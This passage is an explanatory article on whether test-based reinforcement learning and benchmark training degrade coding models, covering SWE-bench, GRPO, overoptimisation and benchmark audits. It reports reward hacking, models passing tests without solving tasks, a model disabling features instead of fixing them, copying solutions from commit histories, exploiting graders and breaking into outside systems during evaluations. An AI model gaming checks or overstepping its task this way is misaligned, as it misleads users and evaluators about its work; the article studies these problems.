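# Does training coding models on benchmarks and test-based rewards make them worse at ordinary programming work?

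## How coding models are trained and scored, and what the complaint claims

Coding models are large language models that write, change and explain software. Programmers mostly use them through assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model read and edit a project's files and run commands. The companies that build these models report progress largely as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a computer can grade by running tests. They also train the models on very large numbers of tasks of the same kind. Many programmers and some researchers complain that this training produces models that score higher but still disappoint in daily work, because they overwrite code nobody asked them to touch, ignore instructions or pass tests without solving the problem. Other programmers credit the same training with making coding models useful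 in the first place.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing and code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a current training process in unusual detail. Reflection pre-trained its model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens (the fragments into which models split text), a little over a third of which were code. A model at this point can continue a file plausibly but can't reliably carry out requests. Reflection then continued training Beam on longer and more selective material, some of it reconstructed from the change histories of real software projects. All training after this stage is called post-training.

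Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers or recorded solutions. Reflection kept this phase short. It generated solutions with an earlier version of the model, filtered them for correctness and quality, and trained the new model to imitate those that passed. The main purpose was to teach the model to follow the conversation format, use the right syntax for calling tools, and reason before answering.

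The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model has no solution to copy. It attempts a task, an automatic check grades the result, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. The check may compare the answer with a known one in mathematics, and it usually runs tests in programming. In *2025: The year in LLMs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) dates the start of the RLVR wave to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the major new training stage of 2025 in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted that December. During RLVR, Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks, drawing on nearly a million tasks.

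### One task from start to finish

Suppose a public date-handling library misreads 29 February, a user reports the bug, and a maintainer fixes it and adds a test. Reflection's pipeline can turn that fix into a training task. An AI agent takes the repository (the project's code and its history) as it stood before the fix, works out how to install and run it, and writes a verifier, a script that runs the relevant tests. The finished package contains a problem statement, a runnable snapshot of the old code, the maintainer's fix as a reference, and the verifier. Reflection then runs the verifier on both versions of the code. The verifier must fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one, and the fix must not break anything that worked before. Reflection also removes later history from the snapshot so that the model cannot look up the answer.

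During training, the model receives the problem statement and the snapshot, but not the tests that will grade it. It searches the files, edits some of them, runs commands and eventually submits. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the model makes several for each task. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% ran for more than an hour. For each rollout, the training system extracts the patch (the list of changed lines), applies it to a clean copy of the project in a separate environment, and runs the hidden tests there.

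The reward is close to all or nothing. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which specifies a loop of this kind for applications with a visual interface, gives zero to any attempt that fails to compile or misses a single requirement. Reflection added a second model that inspects passing patches for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). A flagged patch scores no better than a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection also rewards longer solutions slightly less than shorter ones.

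Training then updates the model by comparing its attempts at the same task and making the steps taken in the better attempts more likely. When all attempts pass or all fail, the comparison provides no basis for an update, so Reflection selects tasks that the model solves some of the time.

A rollout may contain thousands of steps. In the basic method, the final score becomes the training signal for every one of them, as Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, explained to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). If the model repairs the leap-year fault but also needlessly rewrites a neighbouring function, and the tests pass, both changes get credit.

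### SWE-bench, and why an exam can serve as a training ground

*SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for this kind of work, has nearly the same parts. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

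For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, and it returns one patch. Two groups of tests check the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests cover existing behaviour and must keep passing; the median task has 51 of them. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes all of these tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch that fixes most of a bug counts as a failure, just like one that fixes nothing.

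The tasks are real issues, averaging 195 words. The average reference repair changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, in a codebase of about 438,000 lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Many later results are for SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer problem statements and reliable tests.

The method used to build such a benchmark can also produce training tasks. Jimenez and colleagues published another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other projects. These pairs did not need tests because they were used to fine-tune models by imitation. Later collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench added runnable environments, which, according to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), make it practical to use reinforcement learning with a reward based on a final test run. *SWE-Factory* (2025)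 presents a single automatic pipeline for producing both training data and benchmarks. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) likewise describes mining public issues and pull requests for tasks with passing and failing tests. Beam's candidate pool included SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and five other open collections.

Karpathy concluded from this in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that "training on the test set is a new art form". Benchmarks are almost by construction verifiable environments, he wrote, so developers can train towards them directly or generate similar material. The complaint is that a model may practise on many thousands of tasks that share a benchmark's format, source and grading rule, and become better at that format than at programming in general. This could happen even when developers screen out copied benchmark questions, as Reflection does by excluding training tasks whose character sequences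 closely match those of evaluation tasks. Reflection concedes that paraphrases and translations can slip through.

### The harness

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools and runs the control loop, in which it shows the model files, executes the commands the model writes, returns the output and determines when to stop. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five core parts of a harness: tools, context and memory management, planning, subagents (helpers that take over part of a job) and stored procedures for recurring work.

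So a benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found a gap of 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harness for a single model. That is nearly as large as the 22.8-point gap between the best and worst Claude models in a single harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

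Recent models seem less sensitive to the choice of harness. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 tasks about the software that runs AI models for users. Both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, but Sol scored 73.6% in Codex and Opus scored 69.8% in Claude Code, so neither did better in its maker's own product. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded (the model explained only 2.7%), but it had a large effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Hu and colleagues also found that elaborate harnesses lost their advantage on bug repair as models improved, although stronger models gained more from them on larger, open-ended jobs.

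A programmer who updates an assistant may get a new model and a new harness at the same time. If the assistant then behaves better or worse, the programmer can't tell from that experience alone whether the model or the harness caused the change.

### What counts as an ordinary task

The complaint is about the rest of a programmer's work: small edits to existing code, questions about how the code works, vague requests, tasks that take several messages, and code that other people will maintain.

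Test-graded training has trouble covering much of this, for good reasons. Reflection discards software tasks whose descriptions do not settle what the tests will require, including vague requests, because sensible answers would otherwise be marked wrong. It also removes tasks that a reference model already solves reliably, since they teach little, and this presumably excludes many small edits. A question about code yields no patch to test, so Reflection covered such questions before post-training, with explanatory material based on real issues. A test suite also gives a clear repair and a tangled one the same grade if both work. Developers can compensate elsewhere. Reflection, for example, gathered its command-line tasks in seven styles of instruction meant to represent how users write. Still, the part of training that uses millions of rollouts favours precise, self-contained problems of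 some difficulty.

### Three different complaints

People who say that benchmark training makes coding models worse may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one would help little in judging the others.

**Absolute decline** means that a newer model does worse than its predecessor on the same ordinary task. For example, when asked to rename a variable, last year's model might change four lines, while this year's rewrites the whole file. Establishing a decline requires testing both models on the same ordinary tasks in the same harness. Attributing it to RLVR also requires comparing the same model before and after that training, because successive releases differ in many other ways.

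Anecdotes seldom come close to this. On 29 October 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a game developer, Jacob, whose team had asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to apply the fixes from a security review. Astra disabled the insecure features instead of fixing them. That is a bad failure at an everyday request, but Jacob was comparing Astra with a rival company's Claude models, not with an earlier OpenAI model, and he did not attribute the result to reinforcement learning.

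A known problem called overoptimisation could cause such a decline. Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. When a developer trains a model on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what users want, real quality rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Lambert's evidence comes from rewards that a second model learned from human preferences. Tests are harder to game in some respects but miss some aspects of quality, so whether they produce the same pattern is an empirical question.

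**A usefulness gap** is a milder claim. It means that the benchmark score rises by more than the model's value in real work, though both may be rising. Sutskever gave Patel an everyday example in which a user reports a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user reports that, the model brings back the first. A model with excellent scores ought not to do this, but one disappointing session cannot show a gap in rates of improvement. Showing one requires benchmark scores for several successive models and a measure of each model's real value, such as the share of its changes that maintainers accept or the time programmers need to finish a job with its help.

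**Neglect** means that skills nobody measures stagnate or get worse because developers work on the ones that benchmarks score. For example, each release might fix bugs more reliably than the last but be no better at asking what the user meant by an ambiguous request. To show neglect, a study would have to track one of these skills across releases and then show that it improves when developers train for it, since otherwise the skill may just be hard to train.

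Beam's training run partly tests whether a model loses skills that its training neglects. For about an eighth of the run, Reflection trained only on software engineering, and scores in science and competitive programming did not fall. For an earlier quarter of the run, it left software engineering out, and software engineering scores held too. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a period with no search tasks. Intensive training in one domain evidently does not necessarily make a model worse in related ones. But Reflection could check these skills because each had a benchmark, and the complaint is about skills that have none.

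### Who complains, and who disagrees

*We need to RL less*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the harshest recent version of the complaint. It argues that current models hack their rewards because developers are "RL-ing them too hard". According to the post, training works best on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, which it might fail on one try but solve within 64. Such training puts so much pressure on the model to do what the grader rewards that its other dispositions, such as concern for what the user meant, give way to an obsession with finishing the task. The post proposes training on easier tasks, which a model solves within about four tries on average. It also suggests using a large, lightly trained model for conversation and smaller, heavily trained ones for programming.

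This explanation is a conjecture. The post relies on users' anecdotes and on security incidents in which models broke into outside systems during evaluations, not on an experiment that varies the difficulty of training tasks and measures the result. It is also more about misconduct than everyday usefulness. One commenter described a Claude model that found and read a game's code to answer a question about the game's mechanics, and doubted that anyone would give up such persistence. Another said that less reward hacking might make up for lost capability in practice, but acknowledged that nobody knows.

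Sutskever's account fits the usefulness gap better. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he was puzzled that models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lags. He offered two explanations but did not claim to be sure of either. One was that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. The other was that the people who design training environments "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good numbers on release day, and the models then generalise poorly beyond what they practised. He compared models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect this second student to have the better career. Models, he said, are like the first student, only more so. This would explain why models score well but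 do clumsy work, and it would also explain neglect. But part of his account relies on what he had heard about other companies, and the analogy holds only if models generalise poorly, which is what it is meant to illustrate.

Many working programmers describe the opposite experience. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 applying RLVR to code, and that coding agents went from often working to mostly working that November. From then on, he could use them every day without spending most of his time on their mistakes. In December 2025, the commenter HarHarVeryFunny argued on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that early coding models deserved their poor reputation but RLVR had since improved them. Someone in the thread objected that running a program of any complexity cannot verify it, because nobody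 can list all its inputs in advance, and that only a skilled reader can judge it.

Willison's testimony is strong evidence against the idea that test-based training has been bad for programmers overall. It is weaker evidence about how much each factor contributed, since the companies improved Codex and Claude Code over the same months. It is also compatible with a usefulness gap and with neglect, because a tool can become far more useful and still lag behind its scores or stay poor at vague requests. Absolute decline is still possible too if Lambert's curve applies to tests, since more of the training that made models useful in 2025 could start to make them less useful.

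## How a reward made of tests shapes behaviour

Whether more test-based training can become harmful depends on what each update reinforces. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, reports that most open reasoning models rely on automatic checks paired with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Much of what this training does to a coding model follows from simple arithmetic.

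### Four attempts at one bug

In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives an advantage, a number that compares its reward with the rewards of the other attempts:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Lambert explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

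Suppose the model makes four attempts at the leap-year bug. In the first, it fixes the bug by changing 12 lines. In the second, it fixes it by rewriting the module, which changes 90 lines. In the third, it edits the wrong function. In the fourth, it changes nothing and asks whether 29 February in a non-leap year should cause an error or become 1 March. Both fixes pass the tests and get a reward of 1. The wrong edit and the question both get 0, because the bug is still there when the tests run.

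The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training pushes the model towards the rewrite as hard as towards the small fix, and away from the question as hard as from the mistake. (Conventions for computing the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The other common one gives ±0.87 here and leaves the pattern alone.)

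If the developer subtracts 0.005 from the reward for every line beyond the 12 that the repair needs, the rewrite's 78 excess lines reduce its reward by 0.39, to 0.61. The mean falls to about 0.40 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Reward with line penalty | Advantage with line penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-line fix | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.40 |
| 90-line rewrite | 1 | +1 | 0.61 | +0.49 |
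| Wrong fix | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |

Training now reinforces the small fix almost three times as strongly as the rewrite. A developer can evidently add a preference that the tests leave out, as long as a program can measure it.

Even with the penalty, training still makes rewrites more likely. The two failures keep the mean reward below the rewrite's 0.61, so the rewrite has a positive advantage. Reversing this would take a penalty of more than about 0.0085 per line. But at 0.013 per line, a working 90-line repair would earn less than a failed attempt, even when the bug needs 90 lines to fix.

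The penalty's effect also depends on the rest of the group. If the rewrite is the only attempt that passes, its advantage is +1.73 with or without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty out. If all four attempts pass and change 12, 12, 14 and 14 lines, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. An attempt with two surplus lines then gets the same −1 as a broken program did before. When the attempts hardly differ, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow, which Lambert lists among the method's biases. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the same four attempts would have advantages of only ±0.005.

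Counting excess lines requires a reference repair, and a good solution may be longer than the reference. It also leaves a model that asks a question with the same score as one that submits a wrong fix. Asking would score higher only if training included tasks in which somebody answers the question and the answer leads to a better result.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often a pass/fail reward gives every attempt in a group the same result and so leaves the model unchanged. If each attempt passes with probability q, the probability that all G attempts get the same result is q^G + (1 − q)^G. With eight attempts at a task that the model solves one time in ten, that is 43%, and at one time in twenty it is 66%. Their own reward gives credit for each requirement met, unless the change breaks existing behaviour, so failed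 attempts can still rank differently. By the same formula, a pass/fail reward gives no further guidance to a model that passes every time, so it does not discourage the model from passing by rewriting the module.

### What happens to traits that raise, lower or do not affect the reward

The arithmetic suggests how to predict what test-based training does to any particular trait of a model.

Training strengthens traits that raise the reward. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a model testing its own work. A model that can't see the grading tests catches more of its errors if it writes its own tests for everything the task description requires. Attempts that include such tests therefore tend to score above their group's mean, so training reinforces the testing along with the repair. The same habit helps users, which may partly explain why Willison and others found coding agents so much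 more dependable by the end of 2025.

Training removes traits that lower the reward, and asking clarifying questions is one of them whenever nobody answers during training. This does no harm on the training tasks themselves, because developers such as Reflection discard vague descriptions, and a question about a precise one only wastes time. But users are worse off if the model also stops asking when their requests are vague. Whether it does depends on how the model generalises, which the reward alone doesn't determine.

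Traits that do not affect the reward may drift during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses where such drift leads. The paper divides the responses that pass a check into correct and incorrect ones, but its equations hold for any fixed division, including small fixes and rewrites. Two forces determine whether rewrites become a larger share of passing responses.

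Two things affect how often a model trained on test-based rewards rewrites code instead of making a small fix. The first is what the model learns in order to pass the tests. Learning to make bolder edits might turn some failures into small fixes and some small fixes into rewrites. Learning to read the old code closely might turn failures into small fixes while making rewrites rarer. The second is how common rewrites already are among the passing attempts. The larger their share, the more training reinforces rewriting, so a common habit tends to strengthen itself unless the first effect opposes it strongly enough. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward alone which way an unrewarded trait will drift, or how far.

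Such a trait can lead to any of the three complaints. If it gets worse by enough to outweigh improvements elsewhere, the model declines in absolute terms. If it stays the same while the score rises, there is a usefulness gap. If rewarding it would have improved it, developers have neglected it.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimisation curve

The general problem is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

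Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but the reward doesn't measure quite the right thing. So a coding model that passes more and more hidden tests on unfamiliar projects has not overfitted, but it may be overoptimised.

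Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers at the time widely used them to train chatbots. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every step, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models as proxies on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time while tracking the gold reward.

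They plotted the gold reward against the distance that the language model had moved from its starting point. The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

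where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. At first R rises. It stops rising where the slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1, which means that the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it the gold reward falls, and at e times the peak distance (about 2.7 times) it is back where it started. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The proxy's score kept climbing throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

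Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so the gold reward peaked higher and further from the starting point. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In their set-up, it worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, though they warned this might depend on their settings.

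They attributed the downturn mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. If a proxy were just the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted, but the true reward would keep rising.

The curve has held up for rewards learned from preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The attainable gain grows roughly with the square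 root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of human-style comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Optimising beyond what the data can support risks making the model worse.

### When a proxy can be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxy rewards can never rise while the true reward falls. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in the opposite order to the true reward.

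Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no policy can score higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. A proxy can safely leave things out only if their combined value is no greater than the value of each thing it counts.

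Tests for a software project don't measure readability, the size of the change, or what the user meant but did not write down. Suppose one model always rewrites the module and passes every time, while another makes small fixes and passes 95% of the time. The rewriting model scores higher on the tests, but many maintainers would rank it lower, so the test reward is hackable under this definition.

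Nearly every other proxy reward is also hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy that mixes actions at random is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that rank all policies the same. This holds even among policies that score almost perfectly. Any finite set of policies that behave differently has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor identical in its ranking to the true reward, but a language model that samples its output has something closer to a continuum of policies. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem establishes that a pair of misranked policies exists, but not whether training would ever move from one to the other.

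*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised model has a lower true reward than the model it started from. On Gao's curve, the two definitions apply at different points. Just past the peak, true reward falls as proxy reward rises, but it does not drop below its starting value until the model is 2.7 times as far from the starting model as it was at the peak. If a company stopped training between these two points, users would see an improvement over the previous model, but an earlier checkpoint from the same run would have served them better.

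### How far these results apply to executed tests

Gao and colleagues blamed the downturn on outputs straying from the reward model's training data. A test suite has no training data, so a test that compares a function's output with the right answer is as accurate on bizarre code as on ordinary code, for the inputs it covers. Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable when the reward is learned from preferences, because such a reward is only ever a soft approximation.

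*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two kinds of checker by using each to pick the best of N candidate answers. One checker executes the answers, and the other is a learned verifier. With the execution check, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83 as N grew. With the learned verifier, it peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. However, the comparison makes tests look better than they are, because the execution check accepted no wrong answers. The experiment also only selected among answers and did not train a model.

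Ordinary test suites accept some wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates dropped by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, according to a survey by Gupta and Joshi. They also report that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. If the checker accepts a fraction a of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of the right ones, the learning signal shrinks to 1 − a − b of its original size, so error rates of 10% each leave 80% of it. In code training with unit tests, corrupting up to 15% of the results for whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of an uncorrupted run. However, one model in the survey collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong.

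Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey summarises, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage. The harm depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training.

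A model can easily produce a rewrite like the 90-line one, just as it can easily produce the word "python", but the reward favours rewriting over repairing only if rewriting passes the tests more often. Whether test-based training causes over-editing is therefore an empirical question that depends on whether changing more code helps a model pass.

Flaws that occur naturally in test suites have had milder effects than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose original tests accept 15.3% of the answers that a fuller set of tests rejects. On inspection, about half of those answers were wrong. Training against the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, so it produced a small usefulness gap but no decline. One plausible reason is that a hole in the tests for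 one exercise doesn't help with the next, whereas "python" worked everywhere.

A fixed checker does not guarantee such a mild outcome. On logic puzzles where a program checked only the final labels, models learned to list the labels without finding the rule behind them, and the measured reward diverged from the true reward from about step 250. Gao and colleagues also excluded active reward manipulation from their study because their models were too weak for it. Current coding agents run commands in the environment where they work, and Lambert's *Lecture 9* treats their exploitation of graders and test harnesses as today's form of overoptimisation.

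Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers that pass. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately corrupted unit-test results. It counts a reward as error-free when it matches the original test results, while acknowledging that a finite set of tests doesn't establish that a program is correct. Experiments like this can show how well training withstands misreported test results, but not how it affects qualities that no test covers, such as whether a change is small and readable.

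Moya and colleagues come closest to a general answer for pass/fail rewards. They prove that correctness falls while reward rises whenever the loss from a larger share of passing attempts being wrong outweighs the gain from more attempts passing. For example, if 60% of a model's attempts pass and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all attempts are right. If 80% later pass but 40% of those are wrong, only 48% are right, even though the reward has risen by a third. Gao's formula has a peak at a fixed distance, but this fall can start early, late or never, and it can stop again. The analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a good response, so it doesn't cover cases where a model asks a useful question and earns 0.

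They also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record if its only information about correctness is which attempts passed. The record looks the same whether all the passing attempts are right or many are wrong, so collecting more results from the same tests doesn't help. Detecting the problem requires information from outside the tests. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell until they added audits, which revealed whether some of the accepted responses were correct. With a correction based on those audits, accepted errors became rarer and correct responses more common. For the size or clarity of a code change, the equivalent of an audit would be a reviewer's judgement or a separate measurement of the change.

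## Whether benchmark gains carry over to other programming tasks

When a model's benchmark score rises after training on tests, part of the gain may be skill that also helps with other work. Another part may arise because some tests accept bad answers and the model may have seen some of the answers before. Judging how well the gain carries over requires a rough estimate of this second part. OpenAI has twice audited the field's most popular benchmarks to estimate it.

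### How much of a SWE-bench score is skill

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers examined each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any programmer or model to solve.

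The audit covered only the 138 hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were not in the description. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives this function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

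If all 82 problems really were impossible, a perfect programmer who knew nothing about the hidden tests would score 83.6%. The best models had nearly reached that ceiling, so further gains would increasingly depend on guessing what the tests check, which memorized information makes easier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

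Contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark problems or answers. OpenAI checked for it by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

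Contamination can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it equally more useful, even if the model was not trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained on Django's release notes will do better on old Django issues, but this will not help a programmer whose code has never been public.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The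 estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least roughly 14.4% of the benchmark. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, explain part of this. In the remaining cases, the model must have met hidden or misleading requirements through guessing, knowledge of the project's conventions or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

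Even so, faulty tasks can't account for the whole rise. Going from failing every faulty task to passing every one would explain only 34.1 of the 57 points, so the other 23 or so must come from sound tasks. Contamination may have contributed to those too, but OpenAI reported in February that it was much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and that no model could recite a complete fix.

### Scores on private company code

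A benchmark built on private code avoids most of the contamination problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from production systems that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, the model has to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. The instructions explain how each kind of business settles its tax, but the model has to work out how to implement those rules from the code and two connected tax services. Specific Labs tested eight models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses, and ran each one eight times per task.

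Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Specific Labs' benchmark with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. These scores are less than half of the best ones on SWE-bench Pro, but the difference doesn't measure a gap in usefulness. The tasks often involve several services, and Specific Labs calls the instructions slightly underspecified, so the work may be harder. There are also only ten tasks, so a model that learns to solve one more of them reliably gains ten points. Specific Labs chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and a benchmark is more valuable to its owner if current models fail it.

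Comparing two models from the same developer is more informative. In the same Codex harness, OpenAI's Astra scored 33.8% and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2%. The sample is small, but the newer model did about twice as well on code that neither is likely to have seen, which is evidence against an absolute decline.

### Models trained for SWE-bench, tested on other Django work

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after other groups had trained them to resolve SWE-bench-style issues, a before-and-after comparison that neither the audits nor Real-SWE made. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, argues that developers and researchers infer a general ability to program from scores that measure one kind of task.

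Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Shibaev and colleagues reasoned that if training for SWE-bench teaches anything general about working in a repository, it ought to help with other tasks in Django. They took one version of the framework and built three tasks around 359 of its methods (functions that belong to a class):

- in generation, the model writes a missing method from a description;
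- in completion, it sees the first half of a method and writes the rest;
- in repair, it receives a file with one broken method, along with the output of the failing tests, and has to find and fix the fault.

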